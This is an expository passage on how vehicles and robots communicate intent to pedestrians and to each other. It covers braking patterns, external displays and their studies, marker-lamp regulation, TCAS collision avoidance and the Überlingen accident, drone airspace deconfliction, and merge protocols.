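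A car can show that it intends to stop by choosing when to brake. A car travelling at 50 km/h, 40 metres from a crosswalk, could stop there either by braking gently and evenly over the whole distance or by keeping its speed for 20 metres and then braking twice as hard.

| What the car does | After 1 second | After 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes evenly from 40 metres | 27 m away at 41 km/h | 17 m away at 33 km/h |
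| Brakes from 20 metres | 26 m away at 50 km/h | 13 m away at 40 km/h |
| Does not stop | 26 m away at 50 km/h | 12 m away at 50 km/h |

For the first second and a half, the car that brakes late moves exactly like one that is not going to stop. If it brakes early, it reaches the crosswalk about 1.4 seconds later, but the pedestrian may be able to start crossing sooner. The robot that bends its path makes a similar trade-off, giving up a little efficiency to move away from the path it would take to the other goal.

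A pedestrian deciding whether to cross needs to know roughly when the car will reach her, which depends on its speed and distance. Pedestrians in the Toronto footage were far more likely to cross in front of a stationary car than a fast one, which fits the idea that people respond to speed. But drivers also slow down for people they expect to cross, so the footage does not show how much pedestrians rely on the car's speed. It also does not separate the effect of speed from that of distance.

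Early braking may also be hard to see at first. A pedestrian at the kerb sees the car almost head-on, so she relies largely on how quickly it grows in her view. After one second, the car that brakes early looks only about 4% smaller than one that does not brake. Braking harder at the start and easing off later would make the difference visible sooner. Passengers who already know the car will stop may find this unnecessarily abrupt, and a driver following closely would have less time to react.

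Even when a car is clearly slowing, it may be doing so for a pedestrian, for a turn or for a queue beyond the crosswalk. Stopping well short of the crosswalk would help to rule out the turn and the queue. If the turn is only a few metres past the crosswalk, though, the car may slow in almost the same way for the turn as for the pedestrian, and she may not be able to tell the difference until it has nearly stopped.

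## How machines show intent through lights, displays and speech

A light or a few words on the outside of a car could show whether it is stopping for a pedestrian or slowing for a turn when its movement leaves this unclear. Engineers call this an external human-machine interface, or eHMI. They have proposed light strips, screens, projections on the road and a smile on the front of the car. No design has become standard, and some researchers doubt that cars need an eHMI at all.

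### What to show, when, how and to whom

Li and colleagues divide what a machine can communicate into its current state, its reasons and its plans. At the crosswalk, a display could show that the car has detected the pedestrian (state), that it is slowing because she is waiting (reason), or that it will stop before the line (plan). As a bystander, she mostly needs to know the car's plan, though knowing the reason would also let her rule out that it is slowing to turn.

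Li's group suggests giving more reasons and plans to people new to a task, and keeping messages brief when there is little time. These suggestions conflict at a crosswalk, where a pedestrian may be encountering a driverless car for the first time and have two seconds to decide what to do.

Timing is also a compromise. A signal that comes on once the car has stopped adds little to what people can already see. An early signal is more useful, but the car may then be unable to do what it signalled. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) recommends a first signal three to five seconds before the car would arrive. At 50 km/h, the car is then about 40 to 70 metres away.

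Whether a machine should signal with light, sound or vibration depends on the surroundings. Lights can show a position or direction precisely but are easy to miss in a cluttered scene. Sound is easier to notice there, but traffic noise can drown it out and people who hear it all day find it irritating. Vibration can prompt one person without disturbing others, but it can't express much. Lights are useless to people who cannot see the car, and Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which visually impaired people preferred clear speech.

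A message also needs an addressee. Li and colleagues describe a taxonomy by Dey that separates messages to one person, to several particular people and to anyone nearby. A lamp on a car always sends the third kind, so if the car lights it for a woman on the near kerb, a man on the far kerb may think it is meant for him. One of Colley's participants wanted feedback on whether the car had recognised them, which a general signal cannot give.

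It is hard to place a single display where everyone can see it. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon (2026), in *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces*, simulated lines of sight to an SUV in eleven traffic situations. No part of the car's exterior was reliably visible in all of them. The front fenders did best and were reliably visible in seven.

### "I am driving myself", "I am yielding", "you may cross"

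A self-driving car would often show three messages at the same moment, which makes them easy to confuse. "I am driving myself" identifies what is in control. A pedestrian who sees it knows there is no point in looking for a driver's eyes, but not whether the car will stop. "I am yielding" expresses an intent, because it means the car is slowing to let the pedestrian go first. "You may cross" gives permission, and it is good advice only if the whole road is clear.

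A car's software can in principle report the car's state and plans correctly by checking them. Whether it is safe to cross also depends on other traffic, such as a van in the next lane or a cyclist coming up alongside, which the car may not have detected and cannot stop. Each of these three messages can therefore be true or false independently of the others. For example, a car may be yielding, as its display indicates, while it is still dangerous to cross.

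Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon cite a survey by Bazilinskyy and colleagues in which two thousand people judged the clarity of 28 designs. They found text that told pedestrians what to do clearest, but the survey also raised concerns about liability, legibility and technical feasibility.

Researchers call messages such as "Walk" and "Stop" egocentric because they take the pedestrian's point of view. Messages such as "Braking" and "Driving", which describe what the car is doing, are called allocentric. "Braking" conveys less than "I am yielding", because a car that is slowing for a turn could also truthfully display "Braking".

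### One light for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

Colley's group tested an automated car's yielding signal on pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. Forty people aged 21 to 30 wore virtual-reality headsets and took each role in turn, walking across a small room, pedalling a fixed bicycle, and driving with a gaming wheel and pedals. Each went through 18 scenes of 20 to 30 seconds. In half of the scenes, the car had a cyan band around all four sides that pulsed slowly when it was giving way. Some scenes also had bystanders, or someone else crossing the participant's path.

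Participants felt better with the light in every role:

| Average rating | Without the light | With the light |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (−3 to 3) | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Understanding of the car (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.2 | 7.8 |

The light's effects on behaviour were smaller and less consistent. With the light, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner and cyclists 1.4 seconds later, while pedestrians showed no significant difference. A signal could probably help most in the drivers' scene, where three cars met at an unmarked junction and German rules required each to wait for another. When everyone is waiting, road users have little movement to interpret and need something else to break the deadlock.

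The experiment does not show that people understood the light without help. Colley and colleagues write that they did not explain its meaning, but before each scene with a display they gave participants a text saying that the strip would blink "as soon as the vehicle intends to let you cross" (translated). Pedestrians also knew in advance that one of the vehicles would stop for them.

More importantly, the signal was never wrong. The automated car yielded in every interaction, so participants had no reason to distrust the light, and the study could not show whether they would have noticed a failure. Higher trust is a benefit only if the display is reliable. Some participants complained that the light came on too late, and one said that cars with the display seemed to reveal their intentions later than cars without it.

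### Two lanes of messages

A real street often has more than one automated car. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross a virtual street with two lanes of automated cars. The cars came at 14 km/h, four seconds apart. In each trial, the cars in one lane yielded and those in the other did not. The cars in each lane had either no display, text about the car ("Braking" or "Driving") or text addressed to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"). Every participant did all 18 combinations of displays and yielding lane while the headset tracked their eyes.

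With no displays, people waited an average of 11.7 seconds before crossing. Displays on only the near lane cut the wait to 7.6 seconds when they showed messages for the pedestrian and to 8.9 seconds when they showed messages about the car. Displays on only the far lane cut it to just over 9 seconds. But when both lanes had displays, people waited longer than with none, between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds depending on the combination, and reported a higher mental load.

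Displays also drew people's eyes towards the cars that had them. Before stepping off the kerb, participants who saw no displays spent 17% of the time they watched vehicles looking at the far lane. That rose to 34% when only cars in the far lane showed text about the car, and to 27% when only cars in the far lane showed "Walk" or "Stop". Participants who looked more at the far lane before stepping off tended to have more near misses in the near lane.

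With displays, the safety margin shrank whether people crossed sooner or later. Ye and colleagues measured the time between a pedestrian leaving a car's path and the car reaching that spot. In the near lane, this averaged 2.6 seconds without displays, 1.7 to 2.0 with displays on one lane, and 1.2 to 1.9 with displays on both. They count anything below 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

They then checked whether a yielding car's message had misled anyone about the other lane. They counted a person as misled if she spent unusually little time both looking at the non-yielding cars and waiting for them, compared with trials in which the yielding cars had no display.

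| Display on the cars that do not yield | Near lane yields with "Braking" | Near lane yields with "Walk" | Far lane yields with "Braking" | Far lane yields with "Walk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 42% | 11% | 53% |
| "Driving" | 29% | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| "Stop" | 31% | 4% | 11% | 47% |

The top row is consistent with the concern about permission. When only the yielding cars had a display, "Walk" misled three to five times as many people as "Braking". Participants still rated messages addressed to them, such as "Walk", as more useful and more satisfying, so a manufacturer that asks people which display they prefer could choose the riskier one.

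The other rows are harder to explain. "Driving" on the near-lane cars almost cancelled the effect of "Walk" in the far lane, but "Stop" hardly reduced it, although it seems the plainer warning. Perhaps someone who sees "Walk" and "Stop" together has to work out which applies to her next step, while "Driving" obviously describes the car displaying it. "Stop" worked well when the near-lane cars yielded.

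Participants could count as misled under this definition without stepping in front of a car, even if they had quickly and correctly spotted a gap. But being misled was associated with more serious conflicts in both lanes, so it is not just a measure of confidence. The participants were also an unusual group, since all were between 20 and 28 and 35 of the 45 worked or did research in transport.

### When people trust a display too much

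Pedestrians can sensibly rely on a car's light if the car always yields when the light is on, but not if it sometimes keeps going. Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2022) examined this problem in a simulator that projects a street onto the walls of a room. *TransCAVE-E* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which pedestrians met yielding cars, non-yielding cars and misleading displays. The multi-lane paper cites it as evidence that overly prescriptive messages may prompt people to cross too early, even when crossing is unsafe.

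Questionnaires from the multi-lane experiment support the same conclusion. Only 38% of answers indicated understanding or previous experience of external displays, but 72% expressed trust in them. Serious conflicts in the near lane were more frequent among people who trusted the displays more and less frequent among those who understood them better. This is only a correlation among 45 people, and bold pedestrians may be more trusting. But it suggests that a campaign to raise trust in displays could do harm if it doesn't explain their limits.

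One remedy is to display less. *TransCAVE-E* presents a virtual-reality test system in which software infers whether a pedestrian means to cross and changes the display accordingly. In a trial with cars that did not yield, this reduced unnecessary messages by 40%. Decisions became about 13% more efficient whether or not the car yielded, and safety stayed about the same overall. However, the system relies on the kind of crossing predictor that often does badly in a new city. If the software overlooks a pedestrian, she would get no message and might think that the car isn't stopping or that it has no display.

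### Is movement enough?

The strongest reason for doing without displays is that people already judge cars mainly by how they move. Colley and colleagues accept this, citing research showing that road users usually read a car's movement correctly when it is plainly approaching or leaving. They restricted their own experiment to yielding because slowing is ambiguous, since the car may be giving way, being cautious or hesitating. Ye and colleagues warn that a display can add confusion when the car's movement is already clear.

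Supporters of displays can point to people's stated preferences. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon describe an experiment by de Clercq and colleagues in which people in virtual reality held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. Almost all preferred having a display, and text displays required no training. In another experiment, by Guo and colleagues, participants watched video clips of a car with different displays, and 90% rated a display as important or very important to their decision. Ratings like these show what people believe influences their decisions, which may differ from what actually influences them.

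De Winter and Dodou reviewed the arguments on both sides and reached no final conclusion. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon tried to settle the debate with a scoring method of 223 questions on topics such as cost, accessibility and visibility from different angles. They applied it to four displays and to movement alone. Their results favour combining deliberately designed movement with well-placed text. The method makes it easier to see why one design scores higher than another, but someone still has to decide how to weigh cost against clarity.

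None of these experiments took place on a street. Pedestrians in a simulator know that a mistake won't hurt them, and most sessions are too short to show how months of exposure would change their habits. Colley and colleagues mention other studies with real vehicles, including one that hid the driver. Until there is more such evidence from ordinary traffic, the case for displays seems strongest where cars are stopped or slowing ambiguously in a single lane, and weakest on wide, busy roads.

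### Lights, words and gestures on robots

Robots move more slowly than cars and in less regulated places, so designers have more freedom. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals on one robot, the four-legged Spot. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten short clips of Spot turning, passing someone, setting off or meeting a pedestrian at a crosswalk. For each clip, they chose the robot's next action from six answers.

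| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

Without a signal, people did no better than guessing at the robot's intent. Body movement tripled their accuracy but slightly lowered their confidence, from about 4.7 to 4.2 out of 7. Adding a second matching signal to text or speech did not make people more accurate. Confidence fell when two signals contradicted each other, most sharply when the robot's body movement conflicted with its words or lights. Differences in trust between the signals were not statistically significant.

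The test favoured text and speech because they used phrases such as "turning left", which participants had only to match to answers such as "Turn Left". The videos also showed the display enlarged. Someone beside a noisy road, behind the robot or unable to read English would have got much less from the text or speech. The body movements were not designed using any method for making motion legible, so better ones might have narrowed the gap.

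*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such results carry over to a robot in the same room. The wheeled robot signalled either with coloured lights on its base or through a small humanoid robot riding on top, which spoke, pointed and turned its head. First, 97 people watched videos online. Then 139 visitors to the Deutsches Museum in Munich saw the robot in person, in groups of 5 to 30, while an experimenter secretly controlled it.

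People interpreted 65% of the messages correctly online but only 35% in the museum, with the largest drop for lights. Physical presence may not explain the whole difference, since online viewers could replay a clip and see it clearly, while a museum visitor might stand at the back of a group of thirty. But a robot's real audience is more like the museum visitors, so a score from a video study is probably best treated as an upper limit.

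Across both settings, the speaking figure did better than the lights on the three messages that the team compared directly:

| Message | Lights | Figure with speech and gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Something has gone wrong | 77% | 91% |
| Please pay attention | 39% | 85% |
| I am about to turn | 33% | 77% |

The red error light did fairly well because people already associate red with faults. The paper concludes that light and speech were equally effective for errors, but the speaking robot did better in its figures. To signal a turn, the robot ran a yellow light along its base like a car's indicator, but two thirds of people missed the meaning. Car indicators are backed by decades of shared rules and driving lessons.

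The figure's gestures were unclear without speech. When an object blocked the robot's way, 54% of people classed the message as an error if the figure spoke, 28% if it only looked and pointed, and 77% if the robot showed a red light. These percentages probably understate how well people understood the speech, because the robot asked them to clear the obstacle and the list of answers included "error" and "tried to get attention" but not "blocked".

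Schreiter's group concludes that a robot should show its status with simple lights and its intentions with richer signals. That seems reasonable for a robot that meets a few people at a time. But in a warehouse with fifty robots, workers would soon stop noticing constant announcements of "turning left" and would have trouble telling which robot had spoken.

### What the rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation for approving such vehicles as number 185. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

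Under the new framework, manufacturers have to show that their systems can perform the whole driving task. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* counts lighting and signalling as part of that task, along with steering and braking. An automated car therefore has to handle signals such as indicators itself, but this alone does not require it to display "I am yielding" to a pedestrian. How these vehicles should deal with people outside them also remains open, since the agenda for a later UN meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs, still includes "HMI and interactions with other road users".

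A separate UN regulation would cover marker lamps, which show that an automated system is driving. Experts from Germany and the car industry demonstrated blue-green marker lamps in 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps*, 2023). In October 2025 a UN task force presented an outline of the regulation. Several delegations favoured lamps visible from all sides, so that pedestrians as well as police could see them, according to the session report (TF AVSR, 2025). Japan wanted the lamp rules to be ready when the main regulation was finished in mid-2026, but they were not.

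The drafts have since become less demanding. In June 2026, *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a set of specifications from GTB, an international group of lighting experts, made front and rear lamps mandatory. The lamps would come on automatically when the car was driving itself, and nobody could switch them by hand. By September, GTB's revised draft applied only to vehicles fitted with such lamps, and it tentatively allowed for prohibiting their use. The task force was due to discuss further comments on 26 November.

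The lamps would show that a car is driving itself, but not whether it is about to stop. A September proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), lists public acceptance, easier traffic enforcement and a clear path for emergency vehicles as reasons for having them. It calls for a steady light, which matters because the yielding signal in Colley's experiment was a similar colour. If a steady blue-green light means the car is driving itself and a slowly pulsing one means it is yielding, a pedestrian who glances at the car for half a second could mistake the first for the second.

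Just knowing that a car is driving itself may change how people behave. China submitted a survey of 4,865 people to the task force, and GlobalAutoRegs summarised it in November 2026. About 84% supported marker lamps, but only 26% would accept a higher price for the car. When asked how they would react to an automated vehicle, 72% of pedestrians reported hesitating, 78% of cyclists agreed that they would slow down, and 64% of drivers agreed that they would change lanes to keep away. These reactions are self-reported and might fade as such cars become common, but the lamps could at first make people more hesitant around automated cars.

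The United States is revising its lamp standard as part of a wider effort to update rules written for human drivers. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has proposed changes for automated vehicles without manual controls. It expects the wider effort to reduce costs and improve safety.

For machines off the road, the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) comes closer to a duty to communicate intent. It concerns machines with some autonomy whose behaviour can evolve after they leave the factory. Where relevant, designers must enable these machines to communicate their planned actions to operators in an understandable way. As adopted in 2023, the regulation applies from January 2027. Because the duty is to operators, it would more clearly help a worker running a warehouse robot than a visitor walking past.

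## Message protocols that exchange intent between machines

Machines can send each other exact figures by radio and settle within a second or two which of them will do what, whereas a light on a car has to be simple enough for a pedestrian to understand at a glance. A protocol is the set of rules that specifies which messages a machine sends, when it sends them, and how it must respond to those it receives. Airliners have used one to avoid collisions since 1990, drone operators have begun to use another to share low airspace, and carmakers have been testing several for merging and changing lanes. In each case, some people have to act on what the machines agree, and others are only affected by it.

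### Two airliners on a collision course

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is a last resort for occasions when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It works independently of the controllers on the ground. A booklet by the FAA, the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how it detects a threat. A computer on board sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which automatically reply with their altitude. From several replies it works out how far away another aircraft is and how fast the gap is closing, and so how long remains:

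time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

Suppose two airliners are flying straight at each other at 36,000 feet, with a closing speed of 900 knots. When they are 12 nautical miles apart, 48 seconds remain, and the pilots of both hear "Traffic, traffic". This is a cue to look for the other aircraft but not yet to manoeuvre. At 8.75 nautical miles, with 35 seconds left, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. (At lower altitudes both warnings come later. A minimum distance also applies, because an aircraft that closes in very slowly could otherwise get dangerously near without setting off an alert.)

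To choose a direction, the software models a climb and a descent up to the point of closest approach. It assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and then reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. Here, either manoeuvre would move the aircraft by about 700 feet. The software normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can otherwise reach the required separation, which is 600 feet at this height.

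In a perfectly level encounter, climbing and descending are equally good. If both computers chose to climb, the aircraft would still collide, 700 feet higher, so each computer has to take account of the other's choice. Suppose aircraft A's computer identifies the threat first and selects a climb. It then sends B a message that rules out an upward advisory. Before B's computer chooses a direction, it checks for such a message, finds one and selects a descent. B's own software determines how steep the descent should be. Both aircraft repeat their messages every second for as long as the advisory lasts.

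Occasionally the computers on the two aircraft identify the threat at the same time and choose the same direction before either receives the other's message. Each aircraft's transponder has a unique numeric address, and the computer on the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice while the other keeps its own. The rule is arbitrary, but it works because both computers have both addresses and so reach the same answer without exchanging more messages.

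The pilots of A then hear "Climb, climb", and a green arc on an instrument shows the vertical speed they need. They disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. If both crews respond as the software's designers assumed, the aircraft pass about 1,400 feet apart. If only one crew does and the other stays level, the aircraft still pass about 700 feet apart. According to the FAA, safety studies found that TCAS reduced near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, but that it would also cause a few that would not otherwise have happened.

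### The manoeuvre without the goal

TCAS messages cover only the next manoeuvre. Unlike the intent records proposed for industrial plants, they include nothing about what either crew is trying to achieve, and this omission causes false alarms. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and will level off 1,000 feet below another one, as its controller has instructed. TCAS does not receive that instruction, so it extrapolates the climb. When the climbing aircraft is 1,750 feet below the other, it is projected to reach the same altitude in 35 seconds, which is soon enough for a resolution advisory if the two are also converging horizontally.

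The FAA advises pilots to slow their climb or descent to 1,500 feet per minute or less over the last 2,000 feet. At that rate, the projected time would still be 40 seconds when the aircraft levelled off, so it would never fall to the threshold. The pilots are in effect making their motion easier for a computer to interpret, much as a robot changes its path to make its intent clear to a person. The software also delays some advisories by up to five seconds to check whether the other aircraft is levelling off.

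### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. Both had TCAS, but they collided above the German town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. The timeline comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, and from aviation journalist Learmount's account of the controller's instructions.

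| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | Controller instructs the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "Descend, descend" | TCAS: "Climb, climb" |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS: "Increase descent" | |
| 13 | Crew reports "TCAS descent" to the controller | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "Increase climb" |
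| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The two computers had coordinated correctly, but the Tupolev's crew had begun to descend on the controller's instruction just before they received the advisory to climb. In the transcript that BFU published, one crew member pointed out that the device said "climb", another replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The 757's crew switched off the autopilot within about two seconds of their own advisory and descended too. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the 757's first advisory would probably have taken the 757 about 700 feet below it.

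The controller in Zurich was working alone and had noticed the conflict late. He did not know that his instruction contradicted a TCAS advisory. TCAS equipment could have sent the advisories to the ground automatically, but that function was not yet active. The Tupolev's crew never reported their advisory, and the 757's crew reported theirs 16 seconds after the controller had repeated his instruction.

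The rules conflicted on whether the Tupolev's crew had to follow a TCAS advisory, so it would be too simple to say that the crew broke them. One document by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) stated that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory. Another described the system's indications as assistance and left the choice of action to the captain. The Tupolev's flight manual ranked keeping a visual watch and following controllers' instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and treated TCAS as an additional aid. The TCAS manufacturer's guide, which was available in Russian, did tell pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with their clearance. BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes of the accident.

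### What changed afterwards

Advisories now clearly take precedence over controllers' instructions. FAA guidance tells pilots to follow the advisory if the two conflict. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, holds that advisories outrank everything except basics such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. ICAO has also come to put the advisory first, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an article on a site for pilots. Crews may still decline an advisory if following it would be unsafe or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, but they then become responsible for the separation.

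Once a pilot reports an advisory by radio, the controller must not contradict it. Years after the collision, the FAA wrote that most controllers had no other way to know about an advisory, and that late reports had contributed to controllers giving instructions opposite to the advisory.

The software also changed. At Überlingen both computers kept tracking the other aircraft's altitude, and their data showed that the Tupolev was not climbing, but they issued stronger versions of the same advice. The version of TCAS then in use could reverse an advisory, but it could fail to do so when two aircraft were close in altitude and moving in the same vertical direction, with only one crew complying. Version 7.1, which regulators approved in 2008, detects this pattern. In a case like Überlingen it could tell the complying crew to climb and the other crew to continue descending. The FAA claims only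 that this reduces the risk of a similar accident, which seems right because a reversal works only if the pilots have enough time to respond.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) identifies the wording of an alert as a second problem that the new version was meant to correct. Some pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" climbed or descended faster, when the correct response was always to reduce vertical speed. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". Leveling off is often a bigger change than the situation requires, but the instruction is much harder to misunderstand.

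TCAS II relies on rules that engineers wrote by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers specified how likely aircraft are to move in various ways and how heavily to penalize a collision or a needless alert, and a computer worked out the best advice for each situation in advance. The version for large airliners, ACAS Xa, entered the international standards with ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, applicable from 3 November 2022. A companion version, Xo, prevents unwanted alerts when aircraft approach parallel runways or when pilots are keeping apart by sight. Even with better advice, a crew may follow someone else's instructions instead, so the rule of precedence remains essential.

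### Reserving airspace before take-off

Drone traffic management tries to resolve conflicts before either aircraft takes off, rather than in the last half-minute as TCAS does. Engineers call this strategic deconfliction. Each operator declares an operational intent, meaning the volumes of airspace a flight will use and when. Suppose one operator reserves a corridor over a park for a delivery drone, between 60 and 90 metres up, from 14:02 to 14:05. A second operator wants to fly a survey drone across the corridor at the same height at 14:04. The two plans conflict because they overlap in both space and time, so the second operator can route the survey drone higher, send it round the park or delay it by a few minutes.

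The two operators may use different companies to manage their plans. ASTM F3548-21, an industry standard, specifies how these service providers work together. A shared directory records which providers have flights in an area, and the providers then exchange the details directly. To register a new flight, a provider has to show that it holds the latest version of every other plan nearby. If two providers try to claim the same airspace at once, the directory refuses the slower provider's request because it lacks the other's new plan, and the slower provider has to check again. The address rule in TCAS also settles conflicts between simultaneous choices, but this rule gives priority to whoever files first.

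Once the drone is airborne, its provider compares the drone's position with the declared volumes, a process called conformance monitoring. If wind pushes the drone out of its corridor, the provider marks the flight as nonconforming and notifies the providers of nearby flights. If the drone cannot return to its plan, the provider publishes new volumes covering where it might go. Operators must choose the size of their volumes carefully, because a wide corridor makes a deviation less likely but keeps more airspace from others.

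An operational intent does not include the flight's purpose, so operators could declare identical corridors for a drone carrying medicine and a drone filming back gardens. The corridor is enough for avoiding collisions, and omitting the purpose means operators do not have to reveal their business to competitors.

Providers in the United States already use the standard. Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM* quotes Reinaldo Negron of the drone delivery company Wing, who said that operational data and independently verified research validate this way of sharing airspace. Wing has an interest in that conclusion. Cases in which some aircraft do not take part are harder.

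### Part 108 and the aircraft that stay silent

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, and would fly at or below 400 feet. *FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, the consultancy TTP's first reading of the proposal, explains that operators could fly in controlled airspace or over more densely populated areas only if they took part in strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring. The FAA would approve the providers of these services, and an operator could act as its own provider.

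Most crewed aircraft would not declare a plan to this system. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones would have to detect and give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position by ADS-B, a radio signal many aircraft already transmit. A drone would therefore have other drones' plans but would need to predict a crewed aircraft's path from its present movement.

An aircraft that broadcasts nothing would in some circumstances have to give way to the drone. Exceptions include aircraft taking off or landing at an airport, flying in busy controlled airspace, or flying over the most densely populated areas. The right-of-way provision is the most contested part of the proposal. The FAA received about 3,100 comments and counted more than half as discussing it. The agency had considered requiring ADS-B for crewed flights below 500 feet but rejected the idea because of cost.

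The FAA's approach of shifting the duty to yield to the pilot settles who is at fault, but it gives neither the pilot nor the drone the information needed to avoid a collision. The approach has some justification, since a small drone may not be able to detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position in time to avoid it, but the pilot may not be able to see the drone either. Inexpensive equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position would improve safety more than any right-of-way rule, if enough pilots bought it.

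The final text could differ. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026 and sent a final rule for White House review on 10 July, without making its contents public. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency had missed Congress's 7 December deadline and that the rule was still under review. An earlier article, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), mentions that Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

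### Agreeing on a merge

Most messages between road vehicles describe their current state. A car broadcasts its position, speed and heading several times a second, so that others can detect it even behind a lorry. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) reported that more carmakers were adding radio services to new models, and that driver warnings based on these services were spreading, especially in China. These broadcasts show that two cars will reach the same place at the same time, but not which one will give way.

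Suppose car A is on a slip road, ten seconds from the point where it must join the motorway. Car B is level with it in the nearest lane, and both are doing 90 km/h. Their position messages show the conflict at once. The cars stay level if both drivers brake to give way, and also if both keep going, in which case A reaches the end of the slip road with no room to merge.

Two standards offer ways to resolve this. SAE J3186, from the United States, describes an explicit negotiation in which A proposes that B open a gap and let it in ahead, and B accepts or declines. A relies on the gap only once B has accepted. In the European approach, which the standards body ETSI was developing as TS 103 561, cars share their planned and desired trajectories. A's planned trajectory would be to slow down and join behind B, and its desired trajectory would be to join ahead. If B is willing, it changes its own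 planned trajectory to leave room, which takes the place of an explicit acceptance. A then detects that its desired trajectory is free and adopts it as its plan.

The longer A and B take to agree, the harder B has to brake to make room. Suppose B has to drop back 20 metres. If it starts at once, it can brake at 0.4 metres per second squared and will still be doing about 76 km/h when A joins. If agreement takes three seconds, B has to brake twice as hard and ends up at about 69 km/h. After six or seven seconds without agreement, A would do better to give up and slow down. A merge protocol therefore needs an expiry time for each proposal and a plan that is safe without an agreement. The European method already includes such a plan, because A's planned trajectory doesn't depend on B's help.

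We have learned more about the messages than about traffic from the trials so far. *AutoMCM* (2021) describes field experiments that validated one protocol for coordinating lane changes, and others in progress on merging and on platoons, groups of vehicles that travel close together. It described research on coordinating manoeuvres in general as being in its infancy. Separate projects have also worked on merging. *A Lane Merge Coordination Model for a V2X Scenario* (2020) came from 5GCAR, which the European Union co-funded. *Driver Assistance for Safe and Comfortable On-Ramp Merging* (2020), partly from the German project IMAGinE, describes a system that supports the driver without needing an agreement with other vehicles. The system uses radio messages to add to the car's information about its surroundings, and predicts what other drivers will do from their roles in the merge.

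Experiments with a handful of cooperating cars can show that a protocol works when every car uses it. On a real motorway, however, B will for years usually be an older car that cannot reply. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* describes these systems as on a good path to adoption, but only once automated vehicles are prevalent. Even if B can reply, it has little reason to accept, since it loses time and gains nothing.

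### What is declared, and who finds out

| | TCAS II | Drone operational intent | Road manoeuvre messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a machine declares | A direction the other aircraft must not take | Volumes of airspace and times | A proposed manoeuvre, or planned and desired trajectories |
| What it binds | The other computer's choice, but not the pilots | The flight, which should stay inside its volumes | Nothing until the other car accepts or makes room |
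| If no message comes | The computer chooses a direction by itself | Other drones cannot plan around the flight | The merging car has to give way |
| What people learn | Which way to fly | Operators hear of conflicts and deviations | Depends on the car |

TCAS handles a missing message best, because it also measures the other aircraft's movement and can act on that alone. It fails completely if the other aircraft has no working transponder. The drone system depends much more on everyone declaring a plan, so Part 108 adds a separate duty to detect and avoid other aircraft. On the road, cameras and radar still work when no radio messages arrive, so a failed negotiation should delay A by a few seconds but not endanger it. False messages are a different danger, as are agents that agree to do something and then do not do it.

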